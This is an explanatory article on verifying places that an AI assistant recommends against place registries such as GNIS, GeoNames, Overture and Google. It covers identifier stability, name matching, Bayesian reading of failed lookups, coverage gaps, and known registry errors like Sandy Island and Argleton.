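For a stream or valley, GNIS gives the coordinates of the mouth, so a swimming hole 40 km upstream could be exactly where the assistant claimed and still look badly misplaced.

GeoNames covers the whole world, and its *Download the data* page offers the complete file free, with daily updates. GeoNames is strongest on settlements and natural features. It lists 350 hot springs, surely a small fraction of the real number, though some of the 83,000 entries listed as plain springs may be hot springs too. A hot spring's absence from GeoNames is therefore weak evidence that a model invented it. Users can add entries, as Gruber did to tidy up his own data.

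Overture's coverage is almost the reverse, with far more businesses than geographic entities. For November 2026, Overture Maps' *Places Guide* counts 24.2 million places under services and business, 15.6 million shops and 11.3 million places to eat and drink, but only 1.0 million geographic entities. About 61 million of the 88 million places come from Meta and 17 million from BrightQuery. When several suppliers list the same place, Overture keeps one supplier's record without combining the details, so an entry may rest on a single company's information. Each entry also has a score for how likely the place is to exist.

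Some recommendations depend on how a registry defines a place. Overture includes only a "stationary destination in a publicly observable space", which excludes food carts, boats and private homes, so a popular taco cart would be missing even if the database were perfect.

A natural feature such as a mountain peak may appear both as a destination, with a GERS code, and as part of the landscape in Overture's base map, with a code that looks like a GERS code but isn't in GERS. Overture Maps' *Registry* explains that only a search of the GERS registry can tell the two apart. A search for a lake's base-map code will therefore fail even though the lake and the code are both real.

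The main argument for GERS over Google's IDs is independence. Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft and TomTom founded Overture in 2022, and when GERS launched, Overture Maps (2025) pointed out that single companies control many of the other identifier systems. Anyone can download Overture's places data and check it on their own computer, which suits the local lookup that most claims need. The places data also contains no OpenStreetMap data, whose licence can require people who combine it with other data to share the result on the same terms. Google lets developers keep place IDs indefinitely but restricts how they cache other map content, so they can't simply build a private copy of Google's map.

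### How long a code lasts

A code that works when the assistant writes an answer may stop working before the user opens it. Google recommends refreshing any place ID that is more than 12 months old. The refresh is free if the request is only for the ID.

Looking up a Google place ID can return two main errors. INVALID_REQUEST means that the ID isn't valid, for example because software has cut off the end. NOT_FOUND means that the ID is obsolete, which can happen when a business closes or moves, but also when Google updates its database and gives the same place a new ID. An assistant that took NOT_FOUND to mean that a cafe has closed would sometimes be wrong, and concluding that the cafe never existed would be a worse mistake. NOT_FOUND also doesn't prove that the ID was invented, because Google documents no separate error for a well-formed ID that it never issued.

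Google suggests saving the original search so that it can be run again, at the usual price, if the code becomes obsolete. An older version of Google's *Place IDs* adds that the new results may not include the original place. If the licence allows it, it is safer to save the place's name and approximate location too, so that the software can compare the results with them.

The same place can also have several Google IDs. Two answers that give different IDs for a hotel may therefore be about the same hotel, and software shouldn't treat the difference as a contradiction. GNIS also has multiple IDs for some places, by design. Denver has one numbered entry as a legally defined city and another as a populated place.

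GERS makes it easier to tell an old code from one that never existed. Its registry keeps a row for every code that Overture has removed since June 2025, with the location left blank and the date of the last release that included the code. A code with no row was most likely made up or mistyped, but it could also date from before June 2025, when Overture replaced every code and the older ones stopped resolving. It could also be an address code. These were in the registry for part of 2025, but Overture later withdrew them and plans to restore addresses when that part of the map is ready.

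A GERS code can also change while the place stays open. Overture Maps' *GERS ID Stability* gives the main causes. A business that changes its name may get a new code, and one that moves more than a few hundred metres will. Overture doesn't publish a link from the old code to the new one, so the software has to search for the place again. The July 2026 release probably caused more changes than usual, because Overture applied a new matching system to the whole database.

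GNIS numbers are meant to be permanent. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Key:gnis:feature_id*, the numbers of the hospitals, parks and other features that USGS dropped generally remain valid, but people now have to look them up in an archived copy from August 2021. A school's number can also stay valid after the school closes if the building is still standing.

New codes can also fail. Gruber could see his new entry on the GeoNames website, but the service that other software uses returned a message that it didn't exist. Seven weeks later, another user reported the same problem. If a lookup fails for a recently added place, a builder should try again later or check a second registry before treating the code as invented.

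### What makes a registry authoritative

An official entry is authoritative about what the government decided, which may not be what a traveller wants to know. New Zealand has an estimated 56,000 km of "paper roads", which exist in law but were never built. Surveyors drew many of them to give future access to rural land, sometimes without checking whether the ground could take a road. They have the same legal status as finished roads, so a check against the land records would confirm them even where a driver might find a fence and a steep paddock.

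The land record is accurate about rights of way, and a walker may well have the right to cross that paddock. But "take the road over the hill" implies that a car can drive there, and only a map of the physical road network can support that claim.

Registers of premises can also record what is permitted rather than what exists. A council can give an address to a building that a developer never finishes, and a bar can hold a licence before it opens or after it has stopped serving. A National Provider Identifier shows that a clinic has registered for a number, but not that it holds a medical licence, let alone that a doctor is there today. The assistant needs the licensing body's register to confirm a licence and the clinic itself to confirm today's hours.

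Gazetteers often record places that are gone. GNIS labels a feature "historical" if it no longer exists or no longer serves its original purpose, but doesn't use the label for a ghost town that is merely abandoned. GeoNames has separate types for abandoned settlements (50,656 entries), destroyed ones (3,089) and ones that no longer exist (1,555). These entries are correct and useful to historians, but an assistant recommending somewhere to stay has to check the type as well as the name.

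Governments can also disagree about names. In January 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America", but Mexico kept the old name. Google Maps began showing the new name to users in the United States, the old name to users in Mexico, and both names elsewhere. The order also required officials to remove references to the old name from GNIS, so a search there for the name most of the world uses could fail even though nobody disputes that the gulf exists.

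A US federal decision on a name binds only federal agencies and their contractors. USGS says it can't make Google, Apple or a state government follow such a decision. An assistant should therefore treat the official name as one of several and look for the place under all of them. An identifier is more useful than a name here, since a stable number can keep referring to the same body of water whatever people call it. The name the assistant should use for the gulf in its answer depends on the user and the context, not on a registry.

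### Official registers or broad maps

Official registers have a named body responsible for each entry, which usually follows a published procedure, and they don't let the public add places directly. For a pharmacy or a clinic, whether an authority has registered it may matter as much as whether the building exists. The main advantage of broad commercial and volunteer maps is coverage. They include cafes, viewpoints and small museums that no official register lists, and they cross borders, so a builder doesn't have to connect to a different register in every country.

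How to weigh these depends on whether the lookup finds something. Suppose an official register lists 30% of the real places that an assistant might recommend and 0.1% of the invented ones, while a broad map lists 95% of the real ones and 2% of the invented ones. (These numbers are assumptions, and the 2% allows for fake listings and junk.) The table shows how strongly each result counts as evidence:

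| Result | Official register | Broad map |
|---|---|---|
| Entry found | 300 times as likely if the place is real | 48 times as likely if the place is real |
| No entry found | 1.4 times as likely if the place is invented | 20 times as likely if the place is invented |

A match in the official register is much stronger evidence that a place is real than a match in the broad map, but a missing entry in the register is almost no evidence that the place is invented. The broad map is better for detecting invented places. Because an assistant's main problem is recommending places that don't exist, it should usually check the broad map first, then the official register where a mistake would be dangerous or expensive. The order changes if the register is close to complete for the kind of place in question. For example, a national list of licensed hospitals might contain nearly all of them, in which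 case a missing entry is a serious warning.

For a cafe, shop or hotel, a local copy of Overture's places is a reasonable first choice, with Google as the paid fallback. For a canyon, spring or mountain, the assistant should use the national gazetteer or GeoNames, ideally both, because Overture lists relatively few natural features. For a clinic, it should check the health register for permission to operate and a map for the location. For a driving route, it needs a map of roads that physically exist.

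Whichever registry it uses, the software should copy the code directly from the search result and, where the licence permits, store the place's name, type and coordinates beside it. If the code later stops working, those details give a second way to find the place.

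## Matching a name to an entry, and what to say when none matches

A registry search usually returns the entries most similar to the query, so software has to check whether any of them is the place in the answer. If the matching is too loose, an invented place gets the identifier of a real one nearby, and if it is too strict, real places are rejected because of a misspelling or an old name. When nothing matches, the assistant has to judge whether the place doesn't exist or is only missing from the registry.

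### From a name to a decision

The procedure has four steps:

1. Extract the name, along with what the answer says about the place's type and location.
2. Search the registry for candidates.
3. Score each candidate on name, type, distance and address.
4. Accept one, ask the user to choose, or reject them all.

For the Weldborough springs, the first step should produce a name, a type (hot spring), a nearby village, a state and a country. Software that keeps only the name has nothing to compare in step 3. Models are good at finding place names but also pick up phrases that aren't destinations. Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, tested several models on English crisis reports. GPT-5 found at least part of 99% of the place mentions, but 13% of the phrases it tagged were wrong. "The Ambassador of Argentina",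 for instance, contains a country's name but doesn't locate anything there. An assistant that checks its own answer can avoid most of these errors by having the model list each recommended place in separate fields before it writes the prose.

The search should return several candidates, because many places share a name. Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, built a gazetteer of about 51,000 countries, provinces, cities and seas, and 17.1% of its names were ambiguous. Some services return only one match even when others exist, so a single result is no evidence that a name is unique. Google gives the example of a geocoding request for "Madrid" in the United States, which returns Madrid, New Mexico, and none of the other American Madrids.

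Software also has to check for itself how far a result is from the claimed location. Google's text search accepts a strict geographical limit only for general queries such as "restaurants in New York". For a named place, the builder can only set a preferred area, and the results may lie outside it. The acceptable distance depends on the type of place. A cafe's entry should be within a few hundred metres of the claimed location, while a canyon's might be several kilometres away and still be correct.

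The assistant can accept a candidate that matches on name, type and location. If two candidates fit equally well, it should ask which one the user means. If the best candidate shares only part of the name and is of a different type, the assistant should reject it.

### How Overture matches records

Overture has a similar problem at a much larger scale. Its suppliers send overlapping lists of places, and it has to work out which records describe the same place. Overture Maps describes a four-stage pipeline, and an assistant could adapt most of the stages.

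The pipeline first looks for an exact match with a place already in the database. For an existing supplier, about 90% of records match at this stage and skip the later stages. An old mistake can carry over, because the pipeline doesn't score the pair again. An assistant that caches its lookups would have the same problem. Once it had linked the invented springs to the village of Weldborough, every later user would get that link. Cached matches should expire, and the cache should record why the software accepted each one.

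The second stage, blocking, cuts down the number of pairs to compare. Comparing each of 88 million places with every other would take almost four million billion comparisons, so the pipeline selects records that are near each other, then uses a trained model to discard unlikely pairs based on name, category, address and distance. Later stages can't recover a true match that blocking has discarded, so Overture tunes this stage to keep every plausible pair. It found that blocking was the biggest weakness of its previous pipeline, which often missed duplicates that were more than 100 metres apart or had only moderately similar names. An assistant that searched only within 100 metres of coordinates recalled by a model would do even worse, because recalled coordinates are often off by several hundred metres.

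In the third stage, a classifier scores each remaining pair. It is a set of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. It compares names (by both spelling and meaning), addresses, websites, phone numbers and categories, and accounts for the distance between the two places and how distinctive the name is locally. Such a classifier has difficulty telling apart two branches of a coffee chain on the same street, because nearly all their details match. It also has difficulty matching a restaurant to its old entry after the name and phone number have changed.

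The classifier also treats common words such as "shop" and "restaurant" separately from the rest of the name. This is sensible for Overture, since one supplier might write "Rosa's" and another "Rosa's Restaurant". In an existence check, though, the common words can be the part of the claim that needs checking. If software gives little weight to "Hot Springs" in "Weldborough Hot Springs", the remaining word, "Weldborough", matches the village perfectly.

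The final stage groups matched pairs into clusters. If record A matches B and B matches C, all three become one place, even if A and C have little in common. For example, if "Museum Cafe" matches "Museum Cafe and Shop", which matches "Museum Shop", the cafe and the shop merge. Overture keeps one supplier's record for each cluster, so one of two real businesses would disappear from the published data, and a lookup for it could fail.

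An assistant can borrow the wide blocking and the list of features, but it should set a higher bar for accepting a match, because one of the two records in an existence check may be fictional and a wrong match would confirm a place that doesn't exist. Overture's records come from suppliers who presumably had some reason to think each place existed, and a wrong match there loses an entry. An assistant also has no reason to chain matches together. Overture trains its classifier on pairs of suppliers' records, so anyone who reuses the method should add many invented names to the training data, each paired with its closest real neighbour and labelled as a non-match.

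### When an invented name finds a real neighbour

Geocoders often fall back on a larger area when they can't find an address. In an example from Google's *Address validation vs geocoding*, a search for "1 Fake St, Mountain View, CA 94043, USA" returns the whole state of California. The geocoder tries the parts of an address in order, from the street up to the country, and returns the first one it can match. Software that checks only whether a result came back would treat Fake Street as real.

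The response usually contains clues that a match is inexact. It can include a "partial match" flag, and it gives the type of the result, such as a postal code where the query was for a street. But the geocoder doesn't set the flag when it suggests a different address to correct a possible misspelling, so an invented street one letter away from a real one could pass as a full match. Google also warns that a result with rooftop precision doesn't necessarily mean that the address exists.

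Google's separate address validation service reports on each part of the address. It marks Fake St as "unconfirmed but plausible", which means a street could have that name but Google's data doesn't confirm it. Plausibility is very weak evidence that a place named by a model exists, because nearly every name a model invents is plausible.

Business searches have a similar problem. Google's *Text Search (New)* lists queries the service isn't intended for, including a business paired with a place where it has no branch, such as "Tesco near Dallas, Texas". A search for an invented cafe is much the same, so a builder can't rely on an empty result.

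Comparing the returned name with the requested one catches the worst cases, but a similarity threshold isn't enough. One common score is twice the number of characters that two names share in the same order, divided by their combined length. Here it is for two place names that Fernando and colleagues found in New Zealand plant records, and for the Tasmanian springs:

| Name in the text | Entry | Same place? | Similarity |
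|---|---|---|---|
| Bowscale Lake | Bowscale Tarn | Yes | 77% |
| Weldborough Hot Springs | Weldborough Hotel | No | 75% |
| Weldborough Hot Springs | Weldborough | No | 65% |
| Hutt Road | Hutt Motorway | Yes | 64% |

No threshold gets all four right. At 70%, software would wrongly match the hot springs to the hotel and would also miss Hutt Road. Fernando and colleagues used a threshold of 80%, and their automated search failed to match some real places, including Bowscale Lake. Scores that ignore extra words in the longer name are worse for this purpose, because the village then scores 100%.

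Feature types easily separate the four cases. A tarn is a small mountain lake and a motorway is a road, so the types in each pair are compatible, but a hot spring is neither a hotel nor a village. Software can split each name into a distinctive part ("Weldborough") and a type ("hot springs"), then compare the distinctive parts by spelling and look up the types in a table of compatible types. The same test would stop the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" from matching the lake.

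A sample query in Overture's documentation shows how much a match can depend on the type of place. It matches restaurants in OpenStreetMap to restaurants in Overture if they are within about 300 metres of each other and one name contains the other. This test is loose but reasonable when both records are restaurants. Without the restriction on type, it would accept the village as a match for the hot springs if the model's coordinates were close to the village.

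Builders have to enforce the type themselves or turn on enforcement. In Google's text search, asking for a type only makes places of that type more likely to appear. The strict type filtering setting excludes all other places, but it is off by default, according to Google's *Method*.

Type checks can also produce errors. About 3.2 million of Overture's places have no category. *OSM+* (2025), a dataset derived from OpenStreetMap, warns that sparsely mapped regions may have many generic labels. Software should treat a missing or generic type as unknown and consult a second source. A real place can also have several types. A registry might list Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs only as a cave, so the place would fail a strict test for hot springs. When the full name matches and only the type differs, checking the operator's page is better than rejecting the place.

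### How well models choose the right entry

Language models can use context that fixed rules ignore, and this makes them considerably better at choosing between places with similar names. Cafferata and colleagues built an agent that could search GeoNames, read the results, search again and then select an entry. They compared it with an older rule-based system on 969 place names from 47 crisis reports:

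| | Agent | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Selected entries that were exactly right | 88% | 69% |
| Place names given the right entry | 79% | 59% |
| Selected entries within 161 km | 91% | 83% |

The rule-based system placed "central Mediterranean" in Davao, a city in the Philippines, perhaps because GeoNames lists "central" as an alternative name for Davao. It also matched "Dar-fur" to Dar es Salaam in Tanzania. The agent avoided the first mistake, but for Darfur it chose North Darfur, which is only part of the region. With a 161 km tolerance, the agent's error rate was 24% in Asia and 25% in Africa, compared with 6% in the Americas.

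An 88% success rate would be poor for an existence check, since about one selected entry in eight was wrong. The test may also overstate both systems' accuracy, because the annotators built the answer key by reviewing the systems' own output. More importantly, the names came from reports about real events, so the results don't show how often the agent would find an entry for a made-up place.

Methods that need less computation do much worse. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and many search systems rank candidates by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Horde-Vo and colleagues tested five embedding models on four collections of texts, after removing the finest levels of the gazetteer so that the models couldn't simply match strings. In a search for descriptions of Australia, one model ranked Nelson in New Zealand, and Austria, above every major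 Australian city.

The researchers then made the search go down the gazetteer's hierarchy, from continent to country to province to city. This made the models much better at choosing the right country or an entry within it. In one collection, the best model's rate rose from 53% to 91%. The hierarchy did little to improve accuracy for finer locations, and sometimes reduced it. No embedding model came within 161 km of the correct location for more than 56% of the names in any collection, with or without the hierarchy. Embeddings are useful for gathering candidates, but a close embedding shouldn't count as a match.

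The 161 km (100-mile) standard is common in this research but far too loose for travellers. A circle of that radius around Weldborough includes Launceston, Tasmania's second-largest city. Older systems already score highly by this standard. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) cites a version of Llama 2 that scored 90% and 98% on two test sets. It used a method that is still worthwhile, adding the district and country to each name before sending it to a geocoder.

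Accuracy is much lower at street level. *DisasterTD* (2026) used models to locate social media images from the place names visible in them. When the only clue was one ambiguous name, such as that of a chain restaurant, overall accuracy was 29.69%. It fell to 20.21% when the answer had to be within 250 metres, and to 10.01% within 50 metres. With two or more ambiguous names, overall accuracy was still only 31.60%. A chain's name is therefore rarely enough without a street or neighbourhood, and the assistant should ask for one.

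A sensible approach is to let the model choose among candidates, with "none of these" as an option, and then have ordinary software check the type and distance of any entry it chooses.

### What an empty result means

How likely is a place to exist if the search finds nothing? Bayes' rule gives the answer from three quantities:

P(exists | no match) = q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

where

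- q is the chance that the place exists, before the search
- s is the chance that the search finds a place that does exist
- f is the chance that an invented name finds a false match

The earlier example had 1,000 places, 900 of them real (so q is 0.9). If 1% of invented names now find a false match, a search with 95% coverage fails for 45 real places and 99 invented ones. An unmatched place is then probably invented, with about a 31% chance of existing. With 60% coverage, the search fails for 360 real places and the same 99 invented ones, so an unmatched place probably exists, with a chance of about 78%.

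The starting estimate matters just as much:

| Real places that the search finds | If half of such names are real | If 90% are | If 99% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 31% | 83% |
| 89% | 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 79% | 18% | 66% | 95% |
| 60% | 29% | 78% | 98% |
| 20% | 45% | 88% | 99% |

The last column may be roughly accurate for well-known attractions in large cities, where models seem to invent few places. Most failed lookups there are for real places, even with an excellent registry. The first column is more realistic when someone asks for seven hot springs in a region that has one or two.

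The rows for 79% and 89% use the low and high estimates of Overture's US coverage in priority categories, mainly food and shops, from *Places Deep Dive* (Popovic, Piper and Weckmüller, 2026), a presentation to Overture's members. The estimates are based on limited samples and treat commercial map services as the truth, so they don't count places missing from both Overture and those services. If 90% of the cafes a model names are real, a US cafe it names that is missing from Overture still has at least an even chance of existing.

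Matching errors also lower s, because the search misses places that are in the registry. Fernando and colleagues hand-checked a random 50 of the 520 names they couldn't find in any of three gazetteers, and only 30 were really missing. The other 20 included misspellings ("Baffalo beach"), abbreviations ("Cobb V." for Cobb Valley), double names joined by a slash, and ordinary words such as "Airport" that the software had wrongly tagged as names. If a registry covers 95% of real places but the matcher misses one in ten of those, s falls to 85.5% and the 31% in the example becomes 57%.

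Before reporting a failure, software should therefore search again with abbreviations written out, double names split and known alternative names included. Each retry also increases the chance that an invented name will be falsely matched to an entry. If the retries raised f from 1% to 30%, about one in 30 confirmed places would be invented, up from about one in 860. The type check should apply to every retry.

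A builder can estimate s by searching for a few hundred places that somebody has recently visited and counting the successes separately for each region and type. They can estimate f by having a model invent a few hundred names, removing any that turn out to be real, and counting how many of the rest the search accepts.

Henry Spatial Analysis has already done some of this work for places in the United States that have an entry. It combines OpenStreetMap and Overture into a dataset called OpenPOIs, which gives the probability that each place exists and is open to the public. It estimates those probabilities from a sample of places whose status people had checked, with separate models for places in both sources, in OpenStreetMap only and in Overture only, because the three groups behave very differently. Places in neither source have no score, so Bayes' rule is still necessary for them.

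### Where coverage is thin

The formula should use a registry's coverage of places like the one in question, not its overall coverage, because coverage varies greatly between kinds of place.

*Building Bigraphs of the real world* (2025) cites estimates that OpenStreetMap includes more than 80% of buildings in developed areas that hold 16% of the world's urban population, but less than 20% in places that hold another 48%. Street coverage is much better, at more than 95% in 77 of the 185 countries studied, although it is less than a third in a few, including Egypt and Afghanistan. Anyone who tested coverage on streets would greatly overestimate how well the map covers buildings, let alone the businesses inside them.

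*OpenHamoye* (2026) divides Nigeria into 762,751 cells. Satellite-based data shows at least one building in 62.8% of them, but the commercial data includes a business in only 1.6%. The two figures shouldn't be equal, since many cells with buildings have no shop. But the paper cautions that its data on mapped places reflects how complete the mapping is, not how much commerce there is. A failed search for a restaurant in a Nigerian town is therefore almost no evidence that the restaurant doesn't exist.

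Whether a place is missing from OpenStreetMap depends on where it is. Ackland and Basiri (2026) argue in *From Missingness to Motivation* that the map's volunteers map what they know and care about, and most of them live in Europe or North America. Mapping projects aimed at neglected areas help, but people often start mapping because they notice an error near home, which tends to improve areas that are already well covered. Checking a second registry may also help less than it seems to, because if both registries depend on people or companies with little presence in a district, they will often miss the same places.

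Informal settlements combine several of these problems. Many have no official street names or addresses, and their buildings can be hard to tell apart from above. A clinic or food stall there may be known to thousands of people but missing from every registry an assistant can check.

Trails are missing for other reasons. National gazetteers may exclude them, as the US one now does, and walkers often use a name that no agency has approved. Google's text search isn't intended for unofficial or historical names. A map can also show a trail without naming it, so a search by name fails. An assistant should look for a path at the claimed location as well as searching for the name.

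New businesses take time to appear in these sources. Overture publishes monthly, and its suppliers must notice a business before they can send a record of it. By default, Google's text search leaves out businesses that haven't opened yet. Even if a registry covers 95% of cafes overall, it might list only 30% of those that opened in the past month. An unmatched new cafe would then have an 86% chance of existing, under the same assumptions as before.

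Gazetteers miss places even in a well-mapped country. Fernando and colleagues checked a sample of 50 of the 520 unmatched New Zealand names by hand, and estimate that about 312 of the 520 were truly absent from all three gazetteers. Because the sample was small, the true number could reasonably be anywhere from about 240 to 380. Many were old farm stations, camps and tearooms, and some may no longer exist.

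Text can sometimes locate a place that no gazetteer lists. If one plant was recorded a kilometre east of a farm and another just north of it, the plants' coordinates give the farm's approximate position. Fernando and colleagues tested this on 365 places whose positions they knew but withheld, each mentioned in at least three descriptions. The median error was 1.43 km for a statistical method and 1.80 km for a language model given the same descriptions. That is too imprecise for directions to a cafe, but several independent descriptions that agree on a location are decent evidence that a place exists, or once did.

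### Saying what the search didn't find

The simplest policy is to let an assistant name only places that have an identifier. The main objection is that this would suppress true claims, mostly about places that are already poorly mapped. In the example above, with 60% coverage, it would exclude 360 real places to stop 99 invented ones. The models in GeoHaluBench already tended to omit real places more than invent them, and this rule would add to the omissions. The assistant would also keep sending customers to businesses that are on the map, while leaving out a new restaurant in a poorly mapped district.

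I think the objection succeeds against a rule that forbids mentioning unmatched places, but not against one that requires a lookup. The assistant can say that it found no match, and report which name it searched for, where it looked and what the nearest entry was. After searching two sources for Weldborough Hot Springs, it could write: "I couldn't find Weldborough Hot Springs in Tasmania's place names register or in GeoNames. Both list a village called Weldborough, but neither lists a hot spring there." If the assistant didn't mention the village, the user might find it on a map and take it as confirmation that the hot springs exist.

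When no entry matches, the assistant should rarely say that the place doesn't exist. It can say something like "this is probably a mistake" if the registry covers that type of place well and the search included alternative names. For a food stall in Lagos, the assistant should add that the map lists few businesses there, so a missing entry is weak evidence that the stall doesn't exist.

Google's text search returns a link that the user can follow to repeat the query on Google Maps, where they may recognise a different spelling. Results can vary between identical requests, so the assistant should also record what it searched for and when.

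How the assistant should act also depends on who brought up the place. If the model is filling in an itinerary and has ten cafes to choose from, it loses little by replacing an unmatched one with one it can confirm. If the user asks for directions to a particular cafe, the assistant has to say something about it, and the user's knowledge of the name is itself some evidence that the place exists. (It is weaker evidence if the name came from another AI answer.)

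A warning isn't enough when a mistake could be dangerous. If the assistant can't confirm that a mountain hut exists, and a hiker would depend on that hut for the night, the assistant should leave it out of the route and tell the hiker to ask the park authority or a local guide.

### Locations that should stay private

Some real places are missing because publishing them would put people at risk. A refuge for people escaping domestic violence, for example, may depend on its address staying secret. Overture Maps excludes private homes and says it does "not collect or publish data about non-public spaces or objects." That policy is based on what the public can observe, so a refuge in an ordinary-looking building could still enter a supplier's data under the name of the charity that runs it.

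For a place like this, the usual procedure does harm because a successful search turns up a location that nobody should hand out. A failed search is also no evidence that the refuge doesn't exist. Even saying "I found it but can't share the address" reveals that the address is available somewhere. It is safer for the assistant not to look up the location and to always give the helpline or public contact point of the organisation that arranges places. It can check that the organisation exists, for example in a register of charities, but should repeat only contact details that the organisation itself gives to the public.

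Leaving out the coordinates may not keep a place's location secret. In the New Zealand test on 365 places, phrases such as "near" and "north of", combined with the coordinates of known points, were enough to locate half of the places to within about 1.4 km. Someone looking for a refuge could ask an assistant a series of questions about nearby stations, schools and travel times. An assistant that withholds the address should refuse to answer those questions too.

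Nesting sites of rare birds, unprotected archaeological sites and fragile caves need similar care, though usually less secrecy. The assistant can often confirm that the place exists, name the wider area and refer the user to whoever manages access. An identifier can reveal the exact location if it links to an entry with coordinates, so the software should check what the entry displays before attaching the identifier.

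## Errors and closures in the registries themselves

A claim can match an entry on name, type and location and still be false if the entry is wrong. Some entries describe places that never existed. Others give the wrong type or position, and many describe businesses that have since closed. Better matching can't catch these errors, so software has to check an entry's fields against each other, allow for its age, and compare it with a source that doesn't draw on the same data.

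### Sandy Island

In 1876 the crew of a whaling ship, the *Velocity*, reported sandy islets in the Coral Sea, between Australia and New Caledonia. They may have seen a large raft of floating pumice from an undersea volcano. The islets appeared in an Australian maritime directory in 1879 and on a British Admiralty chart by 1895. Chart makers routinely included possible hazards because a needless detour was minor compared with a shipwreck. Later charts added "ED", for "existence doubtful".

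The French hydrographic service deleted Sandy Island in 1974 after an aerial search, and its Australian counterpart did the same in 1985. But a US government mapping agency had included the island when it converted paper charts into a digital coastline of the world, which became the standard one in science. The island was still on Google Maps in November 2012, when scientists on the Australian research ship *Southern Surveyor* sailed to the spot and found water at least 1,300 metres deep. Google removed it that month.

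Some scientists at first doubted that such an error was possible, because other datasets seemed to confirm the island. One global seafloor map gave the spot an elevation of one metre, and maps of sea temperature had a gap there, as they would over land. Both came from the same digital coastline, which software had used to separate land from water before processing the measurements.

An assistant that looked up Sandy Island in 2011 would have found a matching name, type and coordinates in several places. Checking the French and Australian charts would have exposed the error. A deliberate deletion by the body responsible for that kind of feature should outweigh any number of general maps that still show it.

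### Towns that were never there

Checking the feature type is the best way to avoid matching an invented spring to a real village, but it works only if the registry's types are correct. Those in GNIS, the US gazetteer, are often wrong. Its staff took many entries from printed topographic maps, where the lettering for a village and a railway siding could differ only slightly. According to Wikipedia's essay on the reliability of GNIS data, they labelled many sidings, ranches and river crossings "populated place", a term meant for communities with permanent residents.

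Wikipedia editors then created thousands of short articles from the populated places in GNIS, including some that had never been communities. Monkey Box, Florida, is a box in the marshes of Lake Okeechobee, and Fish Pond, Kentucky, is a pond. Jolly Dump, South Dakota, was only a place to load and unload railway cars, but a web search found a weather forecast for it, a Facebook page of things to do there and a travel site offering "everything from cheap hotels to luxurious five star accommodation".

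The mistakes also spread through Wikipedia, where editors often changed "populated place" to "unincorporated community", and Google Maps copied that description. Someone who checked GNIS, Wikipedia and Google Maps could therefore take one clerk's misreading for a fact confirmed by three sources.

The essay collects mistakes in GNIS but doesn't estimate how common they are. It also quotes the official rules, under which the feature types "have no status as standards". A GNIS entry is good evidence that a name belongs to something at roughly that spot, but weaker evidence of what is there. Before suggesting a lunch stop in a tiny "populated place", an assistant should find a second sign of a settlement, such as a census population or a business with a working phone number.

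Corrections to GNIS also reach other maps slowly. Volunteers imported many of its records into OpenStreetMap between 2008 and 2011. In June 2024, OpenStreetMap still had 4,270 features linked to GNIS records that USGS had withdrawn, plus 6,255 whose GNIS number was in neither the current nor the archived data. It also had 7,271 features labeled historical in GNIS.

The 4,270 withdrawn records are about 0.4% of the roughly one million GNIS records on the map, and most are probably harmless. USGS usually withdraws a record because it duplicates another, so the place is real and only the record number is obsolete. But USGS also withdraws records when it finds no evidence that a feature ever existed, and the count doesn't separate these from duplicates. The count also excludes mislabelled sidings that USGS has never noticed.

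### One mistake in many services

Google Maps once showed a village called Argleton in West Lancashire, England, where there were only empty fields. Mike Nolan, who worked at a nearby university, blogged about it in September 2008, and a colleague later walked to the spot and found nothing special. Other web services listed local businesses in Argleton and gave weather reports for it. Tele Atlas, the company that supplied Google's map data, couldn't explain how the village had got there. It was gone from the map by May 2010. Some people suspected it had been added deliberately to catch anyone who copied the map, but Danny Dorling, then president of the Society of Cartographers, thought an innocent mistake more likely.

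An assistant could have found Argleton, a place that doesn't exist, on a map, in a business directory and on a weather site, but all three would have repeated the same error. Counting web pages would have been even more misleading. In December 2009, after news coverage of the error, a search for "Argleton" returned about 249,000 results.

A second source adds much less when it shares data with the first. In the earlier example, a broad map listed 95% of real places and 2% of invented ones, so a match multiplied the odds that a place was real by about 48. A match in a second, independent map with the same rates would multiply the odds by about 48 again. If the second map copies 30% of the first map's entries and compiles the rest independently, its match multiplies the odds by only about three, and if it copies all of them, its match doesn't change the odds.

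Builders can often check whether two entries share an origin. Overture lists the supplier of each place and usually gives the supplier's record number, and OpenStreetMap features imported from GNIS usually carry the GNIS number. Two entries that come from the same record should count as one. Coordinates that match to six decimal places also suggest copying, even if neither registry lists its source.

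### Overture's confidence score

Most registries don't include a confidence level for each entry, but Overture gives places a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to exist. A blank score means Overture has no information about whether the place exists.

A calibrated score of 0.73 would mean that about 73% of the places with that score exist. Overture Maps warns that its scores aren't calibrated to be comparable between suppliers, and advises using them to filter records instead of reading them as precise probabilities. Raising the threshold removes more junk but also more real places. A builder who needs a probability for Bayes' rule can estimate it by checking a random sample from a score band by hand. If 180 of 200 sampled places are real, the true share in that band is probably between about 86% and 94%.

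In a 2023 *Release Notes* update covering three countries, Foursquare states that the label "VeryLikelyOpen" means 95% confidence that a place is open.

Overture has also changed how it calculates the score, sometimes by accident. It announced a new method in March (Overture Maps, *2026-03-18 release notes*, 2026). In April it reversed unexpected changes to the scores of places from Meta, the largest supplier, and extended the use of outside signals to about 10 million places (Overture Maps, *2026-04-15 release notes*, 2026). In May it introduced new default scores for existing suppliers (Overture Maps, *2026-05-20 release notes*, 2026). A threshold of 0.7 could therefore admit different places in February and June even if the places themselves had not changed, so builders should repeat the hand check after any release that changes the scoring.

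Overture Maps also changed how the score treats closed places. In March 2026, its schema reference page *Place* stated that a permanently closed place would always have a confidence score of 0, and the rule was still there in May. By November, Overture's guide described the score as measuring only whether a place exists, not whether it is open. Software that dropped low-scoring places used to remove permanently closed ones as well. A closed cafe can now have a high score, so the software has to check the separate operating status field.

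Overture acknowledges "duplicates, a high junk rate, and low property completeness" in its guide. The confidence score helps only with the junk. Duplicates can hide a closure from an existence check. If a cafe has two entries and Overture marks only one as closed, a search may return the other. Overture Maps' *2026-07-22 release notes* (2026) report that better matching has reduced duplicates.

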